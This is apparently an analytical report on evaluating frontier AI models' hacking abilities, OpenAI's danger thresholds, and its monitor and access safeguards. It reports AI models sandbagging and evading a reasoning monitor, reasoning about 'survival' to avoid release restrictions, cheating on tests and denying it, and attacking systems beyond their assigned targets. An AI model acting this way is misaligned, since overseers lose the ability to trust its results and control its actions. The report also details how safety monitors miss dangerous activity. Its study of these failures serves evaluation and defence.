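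These limits account only for luck. They assume that the next attempt will take place on the same network, with the same tools and starting point. All twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes were on Zero Energy, so they count as only one observation of how it performs on company networks. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from a large group of networks, one success out of one would support only the claim that Astra can beat at least 5% of them. AISI built the network itself, so the result supports even less than that. Another hundred runs on Zero Energy would give a more precise estimate of Astra's success rate there, but not of its chances against Harrow Freight.

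### Why a score may be too low

The tester may not have drawn out the model's best performance. This may have happened in Irregular's February tests. Besides the two Codex models, the company tested GPT-5.2, OpenAI's older general model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.3-Codex by 100% to 86% on simulated network attacks and by 80% to 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But GPT-5.3-Codex did better on the Cyber Range, where it passed ten of the eleven scenarios with results for both models and GPT-5.2 passed seven. Irregular ran GPT-5.2 in its own harness and GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's coding tool, so the newer model may have been more capable than its score suggests. Alternatively, GPT-5.2 might just be good at Irregular's short tasks.

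Testers try to correct for weak elicitation by using several prompts and harnesses, and AISI has published a protocol for such experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still calls its results a lower bound. Testers also have little time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days for its work on Astra, while criminals can keep trying for months and copy what works for others.

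Small token budgets have a similar effect, as the results on AISI's ranges showed. Testers can correct for this by raising the budget until the score levels off, at least with the harness they are using.

A refusal can look like a lack of skill. The clearest figures come from OpenAI's biology tests, where Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about laboratory know-how, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. This correction is deliberately generous, and it suits separate questions better than long attacks, because if a model refuses at step five of a 32-step attack, the tester learns nothing about the 27 steps that follow.

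A version of the model that almost never refuses is more useful for hacking tests, but the extra training may also change its abilities. On one biology test, that version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. On another, the scores were 0.45 and 0.42. These gaps are small and could be noise. Testers can at least avoid relying on the weaker version by running both and taking the higher score, as OpenAI did on the first test.

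#### Failing on purpose

A model might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain doing so. OpenAI reported that the model sometimes reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

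OpenAI later checked whether it could catch such behaviour. Its researchers told Astra and Sol to underperform on a 400-question multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system checked their written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When the researchers also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this finding among the most important facts about the launch.

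Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so its errors aren't evidence that it has ever held back on a hacking test. When the researchers mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to evade it, the model didn't hide its sandbagging. Astra also had several perfect scores, which leave no room for deliberate failure. Deliberate failure could explain a low score, such as Astra's zero on Irregular's seven Elite challenges, but lack of ability is the likelier explanation there. The possibility will matter more when a developer wants to use a low score to declare a future model safe. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but OpenAI's results suggest that reading a model's reasoning will become less reliable as models get better at controlling what they write.

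### Why a score may be too high

If designers plant a route to the goal, the model has an easier job than a real attacker. Testers can avoid this by using real products, as Irregular does in FrontierCyber, but failures then become harder to interpret. An Elite challenge has no known solution, so a model that fails it may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find.

Leaked answers can come from the training data or from the test itself. In one ExploitBench task, Astra couldn't exploit the intended flaw, so it recalled a different, publicly known one and used that to run its code. In a biology test, early versions of a model inferred that each question had exactly one right answer from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. OpenAI has retired that test.

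Designers can limit leaks by cutting off the internet and by using flaws published after the model's training, though these flaws no longer prevent leaks once a later model has trained on them. In ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models turn known flaws into working exploits, an AI judge also checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. But automatic checks make mistakes. OpenAI had to improve the public grader for another benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, after finding that it couldn't reliably identify which flaw a solution had used.

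A test can also mislead when its target is easier to attack than the real system. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser while experts watched but were not allowed to offer ideas. The model succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. The second run was a good way to handle the unrealistic condition because it tested directly whether the missing protections mattered.

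Defenders are harder to add to a test. One Cyber Range scenario, EDR Evasion, temporarily locks the model out if it triggers too many alerts at once. This makes the target more like a defended one, but the lockout follows a fixed rule that a model may be able to learn, whereas a security team might respond differently each time.

### Shortcuts

GPT-5.3-Codex at first reached the flag in EDR Evasion by a route OpenAI had not planned. A logging service in the test environment exposed secrets by mistake, and the model used them to delete the alerts that were blocking it. In another scenario, HTTPS Oracle, it used a similar fault to recover a password that it was meant to obtain by finding a weakness in the encryption. After OpenAI fixed both faults, the model failed EDR Evasion in every trial but solved HTTPS Oracle as intended.

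Both shortcuts gave invalid scores because the model skipped the evasion and the exploitation of faulty encryption that the scenarios were supposed to measure. The shortcuts were still real hacking. An intruder who found the administrator's password in one of Harrow's log files would use it instead of cracking the encryption. OpenAI calls the model's behaviour "realistic but unintended tradecraft". A tester should therefore record that the model can find and use exposed secrets, but leave open whether it has the skill that the scenario was meant to measure. Only the repeated trials settled that question, and the model showed the skill in one scenario but not the other.

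The treatment of shortcuts can change a result completely. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
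| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though nobody knows whether it could have, while counting it as success gives the model credit for software work it didn't do. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions.

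#### How common are they?

In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had examined for cheating tried to cheat on its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Common examples included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that weren't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

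An AI monitor counted the cases of cheating and may have missed some, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. One task was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model kept looking for a way round and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and the score alone would have shown only an ordinary failure.

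When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes capability results. It writes that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has reported. It can't be certain, because a shortcut that nobody noticed would look like a legitimate success.

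#### The test that tempted models to leave the task

After its agents compromised Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether models attack systems outside their assigned target. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym and planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get the planted flag in 56% of runs. (The later system card gives 55.4% at the highest reasoning effort.) Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

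Astra's zero reflects its choices, not its ability. When OpenAI's researchers told it to attack the planted targets in a separate experiment, it sometimes succeeded.

The test isn't a reliable measure of Astra's general restraint either, as OpenAI acknowledges, because it covered only two planted services. AISI placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly ruled out using it. In September, AISI reported that Astra attacked such targets more often than previous OpenAI models had, so the two tests seem to rank Astra and its predecessors in opposite orders. Astra also often considered whether AISI's environment was fake, and AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected its behaviour.

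### When every model gets full marks

A test also stops being useful when models become too good for it. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, the result provides one bit of information. If it has a 99% chance, the result provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because the tester could have guessed it. A benchmark full of such tasks is called saturated, and it can't tell apart a model that barely gets full marks and one that is far better.

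By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench as saturated, seven months after using them to help place GPT-5.3-Codex in the High category. Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Among Irregular's short tasks, only those on evasion, where Astra averaged 52%, can still measure improvement.

Saturation is most damaging when a test is used to rule out a danger. A developer can use a canary threshold to clear models that score below it. Once every new flagship model scores above the threshold, the developer can no longer use it to clear any of them, even a harmless one. The test can still be used to clear smaller models, and a sudden drop in scores may reveal a fault in the setup.

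Very hard tests have the opposite problem, as when the two Codex models scored zero on CyScenarioBench. A developer needs tests that current models pass some of the time, but such tests have become too easy for recent models within months.

### Does proof require a real attack?

Every simulation leaves something out, but testers can attack real software in a laboratory without harming anyone. Astra's browser exploit worked in a laboratory on the official release of a widely used product, and OpenAI then reported the flaws to its maintainers. Such tests can supply nearly all the proof anyone could ask for on one route to a High rating, which concerns finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities.

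Whole networks are harder to test, but security firms already attack their clients' networks with permission, sometimes without warning the staff who would have to respond. Harrow could hire a firm to let an AI agent try to steal its bid. The test would include real employees, old files and an administrator who might not read the alerts. It would be expensive and would need strict limits on what the agent could reach, especially because models often stray from their assigned task. Still, a success would be strong evidence that the model can automate an attack on a defended company.

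A criminal attack might prove less than the Hugging Face incident, which was unusual because OpenAI had run the agents itself and could examine their records. Investigators usually see what happened on the victim's computers, but may not be able to tell whether a person or a model chose each step. They also don't know how many attempts failed before one worked.

The argument is right about scale, because testers cannot cause the severe harm that OpenAI's framework describes just to find out whether a model is capable of it. A single attack, real or simulated, also cannot establish what a model could do to hardened targets in general. If OpenAI had waited for definitive evidence before adding safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, that evidence might have come from an actual disaster.

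## When does a developer declare a danger threshold crossed?

OpenAI couldn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but it still had to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company makes such decisions:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests, and experts examine some abilities in more depth.
2. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold. A separate Safeguards Report covers the protections and how OpenAI verified them.
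3. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reviews both reports and judges how much risk remains. It can recommend release, further testing or stronger protections.
4. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and commits to reassessing the safeguards if new evidence appears.

In February 2026, the automated hacking tests were CTFs, CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range, each with its own canary threshold. Earlier models had fallen short of at least one of these thresholds, but the advisory group and leadership still reviewed the models' scores alongside other evidence before concluding that the models were below High.

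The GPT-5.3-Codex system card doesn't give the three canary thresholds, so outsiders can't check how close a model came to them. It does give the warning level for one biology test, on laboratory troubleshooting, as 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

The decision on GPT-5.2-Codex is hard to reconstruct because of the missing numbers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (18 December 2025) calls the model "very capable" at hacking and predicts that models will soon cross the High threshold. The advisory group and the leadership decided that GPT-5.2-Codex had not crossed it, because the model wasn't consistent enough. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex passed every threshold.

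OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, where the two models' scores differed by only about three attempts. If the threshold lay between those scores, which model passed could have been due to chance. The reviewers may instead have relied on the Cyber Range, where the gap was much larger.

### From below High to Critical

| Date | Model | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High |
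| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High, because OpenAI couldn't rule it out |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, before release | Possibly Critical, because OpenAI couldn't rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Meets Critical |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Meet Critical |

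The August decision followed the same rule as the one in February. After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical, and announced this the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI took these steps 25 days before it concluded that the threshold had been crossed.

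On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold. This claim requires positive evidence, so it is stronger than the one OpenAI made about GPT-5.3-Codex, when failing to rule out High was enough for the designation.

The Critical threshold is also harder to apply on time. It requires safeguards during development, but a developer can only test a model that it has already partly built, so some of the development that the safeguards should cover is over before a test can show that they are needed. OpenAI reduced this problem for Astra by tightening its training controls after the Hugging Face incident, before it had reason to think that Astra might be Critical. A developer could also test intermediate versions often, or apply the safeguards as soon as it expects the next model to cross the threshold.

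OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains the most recent of these decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. He adds that there is no higher level to test for, and that Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. However, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per successful run on Zero Energy was about 60% lower than its predecessor's. The rating does not show this difference, because it is the same for both models.

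### What the experts saw Astra do

Much of OpenAI's evidence for the Critical rating came from the tests in which its security experts watched Astra without offering ideas. This made the tests harder for Astra, because human researchers usually tell an AI agent where to look and stop it from pursuing dead ends.

OpenAI also gave the model the target's source code, common research tools and access to the web. The model could run up to 64 subagents, which are extra copies of an AI agent that work on parts of the job.

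In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a full compromise. Opening a prepared file in the browser was enough to let the attacker run commands on the computer. Astra started with a less protected copy of the browser and eventually made the attack work on the official release too.

In the other test, Astra started as an ordinary user of a hardened operating system and gained full administrator rights within 12 hours. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September describes an attack that combined several flaws, while its system card, published two days later, describes several discoveries but only one flaw in the finished exploit. Astra took over the machine in both accounts, so the difference doesn't affect the rating.

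At Harrow Freight, the browser attack could give an attacker first access if an employee opened the file. The other attack would match the step of gaining privileges. Neither test required Astra to find the computer holding the bid, move towards it through the office network or copy the bid.

### Which Critical condition does this meet?

The expert tests address the first of the two Critical conditions, which concerns zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems. OpenAI doesn't say which condition Astra met, but its plain-language summary of the decision closely follows the first. The tests OpenAI ran itself for the September system card also concern software flaws and exploits, and none simulates an attack on a whole company network. Irregular's CyScenarioBench came closest to testing the second condition, on novel end-to-end attacks.

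Astra clearly met parts of the first condition. The flaws were unknown, the exploits worked and the targets were hardened. The experts gave Astra a second instruction, to adapt the browser exploit, but didn't tell it how.

The "many" requirement is harder to satisfy. OpenAI writes that it tested Astra on hardened software "including" a browser and an operating system, so there may have been other targets, but the published account doesn't give the total. Two successes out of two would be strong evidence that Astra can attack hardened software in general, while two out of twenty would be much weaker evidence.

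Other results add products to the list, but those products aren't necessarily hardened. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench contains 22 challenges built on software similar to what OpenAI uses internally, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. However, OpenAI says these programs are a first layer of protection and that its security doesn't depend on them. In Irregular's tests, Astra also found a flaw that let someone without a login read and change data in a widely used cloud database.

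Evidence from November adds many more flaws, again mostly in a browser and an operating system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown. Because researchers were using the model as a tool, these results don't show how much it could have done alone.

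A laboratory test by Dragos, a company that secures industrial equipment, comes closer to matching the phrase "critical systems" because it involved industrial software as well as ordinary computers. Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, said a model received almost no information about a mock power plant. The model worked out which machines belonged to the industrial equipment, then found two zero-days in software that engineers use to manage the plant's protective devices.

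Zero Energy is better evidence for the second condition, because the Astra models worked through a hardened network when given little more than an objective. AISI published that result three months after OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so in September the public evidence for the rating was mainly exploits. Either condition is enough for a Critical rating, so the rating could be correct even if Astra had been unable to complete a network attack.

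### Can Irregular and OpenAI both be right?

A few paragraphs after describing the browser compromise, the system card reports that Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. It doesn't reconcile the two results.

They are compatible, because Irregular was describing its own tests. Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, but a model that could solve one in five targets of that difficulty would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21), if it had one independent try at each. Irregular also ran its tests without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web. Irregular's browser challenge had no sandbox for Astra to escape.

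One confirmed success on a hardened browser shows that Astra can compromise at least one such target under favourable conditions. Irregular's seven failures don't disprove this, but they count against the claim that Astra can break into most hardened systems. Both results fit the Critical definition if "many" means a large number of systems worldwide, but the published evidence is insufficient if it means most of the systems an attacker might choose.

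Irregular also warned that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets. The disagreement is therefore about how well Astra does against the strongest defences, and a criminal could do a lot of damage by attacking systems with weaker ones.

OpenAI's test conditions seem more relevant to a government or a well-funded criminal group, which could also supply source code and run dozens of agents for days, than to a lone criminal with a subscription. OpenAI was right to give the Critical rating on this evidence, because its framework covers severe harm and well-funded attackers are among those most likely to cause it. But the evidence is stronger for "some hardened systems" than for "many".

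### Restricting a model or restricting some of its uses

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and released it only to selected partners. OpenAI released Astra much more widely but restricted what most customers could do with it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, the public version helps with secure code review but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw.

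Anthropic's approach depends less on telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, because most potential attackers can't use the model. However, it also denies access to people who want the model for unrelated work. OpenAI's approach gives those people access, but its safeguards must then work for many more users. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained specifically for security work, to a short list of approved customers, much as Anthropic had done.

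### Acting before there is proof

A developer can justify safeguards without being sure that a model is dangerous. Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, H the expected harm from misuse if it does, r the share of that harm that the safeguards would prevent, and C their total cost. The safeguards are worthwhile if:

p × r × H > C

Suppose misuse of a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm, and safeguards costing $100 million would prevent half of it. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the model has more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. Waiting until the danger is nearly certain makes sense only if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm they would prevent.

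The time needed to build safeguards strengthens this argument. OpenAI writes that the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex took months of work, but only seven weeks separated the model it judged to be below High from the one it couldn't rule out as High. A company that waited for proof before starting this work could have released several more models before finishing it.

A developer could avoid that delay by preparing safeguards in advance and leaving them off until it had proof, but it would then learn little about how they perform with real users. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with each launch since February, so when it released its first Critical model, it already had seven months of experience using them on less capable models.

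Critics of precaution can reasonably dispute the values used in the formula. The cost C includes every flaw that a defender fails to fix because the model refused to help. If those unfixed flaws raised the cost in the example to $2 billion, the safeguards would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 40%. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" whether the company thinks the probability is 5% or 90%.

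OpenAI acknowledges that its checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate security work, and sometimes long tasks that don't appear to involve security. It expected the checks to interfere more at launch than it ultimately intends. For example, Harrow's IT contractor might need a proof-of-concept exploit to convince the company to take its booking site offline for repairs, but Astra would refuse to write one.

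Special access for defenders reduces this problem, but mainly for those who get it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, credits GPT-6 Cyber with finding serious flaws that remained after several earlier generations of AI models had helped secure the browser. Mozilla has released fixes to all its users, so people without access can benefit too. OpenAI also sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of Linux. But a small software project that OpenAI hasn't examined doesn't get the model or such patches.

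Restrictions also become much less useful once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the Astra models' level during 2027, so the restrictions may delay attackers by only months. That delay still helps if defenders use it to fix flaws, which is a good reason to give defenders access quickly instead of lifting the restrictions for everyone.

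#### OpenAI as judge of its own models

Another objection is that OpenAI profits from releasing the models it judges. OpenAI's own staff make up the advisory group, and the company's leadership can reject the group's advice. The public sees only a summary of the Safeguards Report, partly because the full version could help attackers.

A company that rates its own models could be tempted to rate one too low, since a higher rating brings costly restrictions. It could also gain from a high rating, which advertises the model's power to security customers. OpenAI's record in 2026 doesn't fit a simple pattern of underrating models to avoid restrictions, because the company twice accepted restrictions before it had proof that a model had crossed the threshold. Outside tests provide some check on both temptations, but Irregular ran its tests in cooperation with OpenAI, and no outside tester could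 overrule the company's decision.

OpenAI could announce its canary thresholds before testing a model, state which Critical condition the model met, and report how many hardened targets the experts tried. It would still make the final decision, but others could check whether it had followed its own rules, and none of this information would be useful to an attacker.

The framework also allows OpenAI to relax those rules if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's. The exception is reasonable, because strict safeguards would burden OpenAI's customers and do little to stop attackers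 if a rival offered the same abilities without restrictions. But OpenAI would decide whether each condition had been met, at a time when it was losing customers to that rival.

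## What safeguards stand between a malicious user and the model?

Suppose that in February 2026 someone asks Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to test Harrow Freight's booking site and show how an outsider could get in. The user may be the contractor who maintains the site or someone working for a rival company. The model behind Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, would do much the same work for either. To stop the rival without stopping the contractor, OpenAI surrounded the model with several layers of safeguards, which it calls a safety stack.

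### Why the wording of a request isn't enough

A filter can block nearly all the instructions for making nerve gas that it detects, because hardly any customers need them for legitimate work. Blocking hacking requests as broadly would stop people from using the model to test the security of their own websites. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that no system could be guaranteed to prevent misuse for hacking "without severely impacting defensive uses".

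OpenAI therefore sorts requests into three main categories. "Dual use" means that both defenders and attackers have a use for the help.

| Category | What it covers | At Harrow |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Ordinary or educational security work that could also help an attacker | Explaining why the login page is weak |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, large-scale scanning, or an agent that looks for flaws by itself, but no theft or damage | Letting the agent look for a way into the site |
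| Harmful actions | Unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing data or passwords | Copying the bid |

The line between high-risk dual use and harmful actions depends partly on permission, which the model can't verify. The contractor could attach a letter from Harrow's management, but the rival's hacker could forge one. A session can also move from one category to another. It might begin with an explanation of the login page and end with an agent copying files, so OpenAI's automated checks cover the model's commands and answers as well as the user's request.

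### The request's path in February

The first layer is the model's own training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to help with low-risk requests and to refuse harmful actions or steer the user away from them. The system card is less clear about high-risk requests. According to its summary list, the model completes dual-use requests in general, but according to its detailed description, the model gives the most helpful answer it can without the high-risk information. If the detailed description is right, the contractor might get a list of likely weaknesses and advice on fixing them, but no working attack.

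A fast classifier also checks whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. This one does, so the classifier passes it to a second AI model, the reasoning monitor, which categorizes the request or the response. OpenAI had built a similar two-stage system for biology when it released ChatGPT agent in 2025.

### How many of the flags are correct?

Two measures of a monitor's accuracy are recall, the share of dangerous items that it flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. A monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall but very low precision.

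OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. An example counted as dangerous if it was high-risk dual use or a harmful action.

| What the monitor checked | Recall | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| User requests | 77.8% | 37.1% | 1.7 |
| Model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 3.1 |

Recall is higher for responses than for requests, perhaps because a response shows what the model did, while a request may not make clear what the model will do. OpenAI favoured recall and accepted that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk work. OpenAI also lists reliability above 99.9%, which presumably refers to uptime rather than accuracy.

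The examples were deliberately difficult, including attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between low and high risk. Recall is therefore probably better on everyday traffic. But the monitor only checks what the first classifier flags, and OpenAI set that classifier to find at least 90% of cybersecurity content. If the two stages' errors were independent, together they would catch about 80% of dangerous responses (0.90 × 0.888 ≈ 0.80). The real figure could be higher, because a serious attack may be easier to recognise as cybersecurity than a passing question about passwords.

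Precision could be far worse in everyday use than in the test, because dangerous requests are rare there. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall, and f the share of harmless requests that the monitor flags by mistake:

precision = rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

In a hypothetical service, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 88.8% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags about 89 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Under 1% of its flags are correct, even though it classifies about 99% of all requests correctly. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about one harmless request in 11,000.

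### What OpenAI does with a flag

When most flags are wrong, it makes no sense to ban everyone who triggers one. In February, OpenAI took the milder step of sending suspicious requests to GPT-5.2. It warned developers that legitimate security work, and even unrelated work, could trigger the switch. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program showed users a notice, though API request logs also listed the model that had answered.

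Rerouting is a small inconvenience to the contractor, who still gets an answer, but it is a fairly weak barrier against the rival's hacker. GPT-5.2 performed strongly on Irregular's short network attacks, so an attacker rerouted to it would lose some ability at long attacks but still have a capable assistant.

OpenAI also counts each account's flags over time. It uses automated analysis to examine suspicious accounts more closely, and human reviewers check some high-risk cases. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict access to the model's hacking abilities, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

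In theory, counting flags per account makes it much more likely that an account under review belongs to an attacker. Suppose each account sends 20 requests, one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker whose requests are all harmful, and OpenAI reviews any account with four or more flags. At the hypothetical service's error rates, an innocent user has about a 0.004% chance of reaching four flags, and the attacker is almost certain to reach them. About 70% of the accounts under review would then belong to attackers.

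False alarms don't fall on innocent users at random, although that calculation assumes they do. Harrow's contractor tests websites for a living and might trigger the monitor every day. If even one account in a thousand belonged to somebody like that, honest professionals would outnumber attackers ten to one among the accounts under review. Counting more alarms can't separate the two groups, because their requests look alike. OpenAI needs information from outside the conversation, most obviously the user's identity.

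This is the purpose of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched with the model. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for a whole team. The programme covers work such as attacking a client's systems with authorisation and analysing malicious software. OpenAI still forbids members from stealing data, creating or deploying malicious software, or testing systems without permission, and it continues to monitor them. A verified contractor could keep testing Harrow's site but could lose access by repeatedly asking for harmful actions.

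### What had changed by Astra

In February, any logged-in user could use the high-risk abilities by default until the monitoring system flagged their activity. By July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its monitors blocked agents from searching for flaws on a large scale and blocked the development of chained exploits, unless the user belonged to the trusted-access programme. The February safeguards focused on sustained campaigns by sophisticated attackers, and the OpenAI system card for GPT-5.6 adds small, moderately skilled groups that attack many poorly protected targets at once.

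OpenAI also began to monitor the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces each piece of text. Classifiers check these numbers for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. If they find one, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen, runs a separate check on the content, and then blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for every model because the patterns differ. It used them on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not on Luna, the smallest of the three.

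Pausing and then running a second check is a sensible way to use an imprecise alarm, since a false alarm may delay an honest user only briefly. Overall, though, the new safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged the inconvenience to users and let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model. It reported that the whole system had 80.6% recall on difficult cybersecurity cases, but this time it did not publish precision. The tenfold increase could therefore come from catching more attackers, blocking more honest work, or both.

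With Astra, OpenAI made more use of what it knows about an account. For accounts it considers risky, it can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most of the dual-use help the standard setting allows. It also gives its monitors more context for these users, including activity across several conversations. An attacker might ask about Harrow's login page on Monday and its database on Thursday, and neither conversation would look alarming alone. But false alarms now do more harm, because an honest researcher whom OpenAI wrongly considers risky gets a less helpful model for every later security question and may have to apply for trusted access to escape the restriction.

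#### Watching the model as well as the user

Astra's safeguards also have to deal with harm that no user asked for, as in the Hugging Face incident. The agents in that incident were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented it. For Astra, OpenAI added a separate monitor based on one it uses internally. The monitor checks the model's written reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data without permission. If it finds a serious problem, it can pause or end the session. Users of ChatGPT and Codex can sometimes review what happened and resume.

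OpenAI warns that harm can occur before this monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance. Its coverage also depends on how customers connect to the model. For some requests, the system can't join the separate steps into one session or pause the work automatically.

Astra can also control its written reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning less reliable. OpenAI had already seen this ability when it told the model to underperform covertly. Monitoring the model's actions helps a lot. In a related experiment, researchers told Astra and the smaller GPT-6 Sol to hide attacks on planted targets. A monitor with access to everything the models did caught every successful attack, probably because the actions were so incriminating. A subtler change, such as a small error in Harrow's backup settings, might leave less obvious evidence.

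### Who gets the fuller version?

OpenAI launched Daybreak, a broader security programme, in May 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers into which OpenAI divided access in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the usual blocks on security requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking research. Applicants must prove their identity and make legal declarations about their work, and OpenAI monitors what they do.

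The tiers greatly affect what a user can get. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Blue did little for the most advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits, of which Astra fully completed only 3.5%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of a set of such requests.

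These figures show how much now depends on identity checks. Astra can write the exploit in either case, so a criminal who takes over a Blue member's account gets most of what OpenAI withholds from the public. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with hardware security keys, which are small physical devices. Because members run the models with reduced safeguards, OpenAI also urges them to isolate the agents and to use a Codex mode that reviews risky actions before they run.

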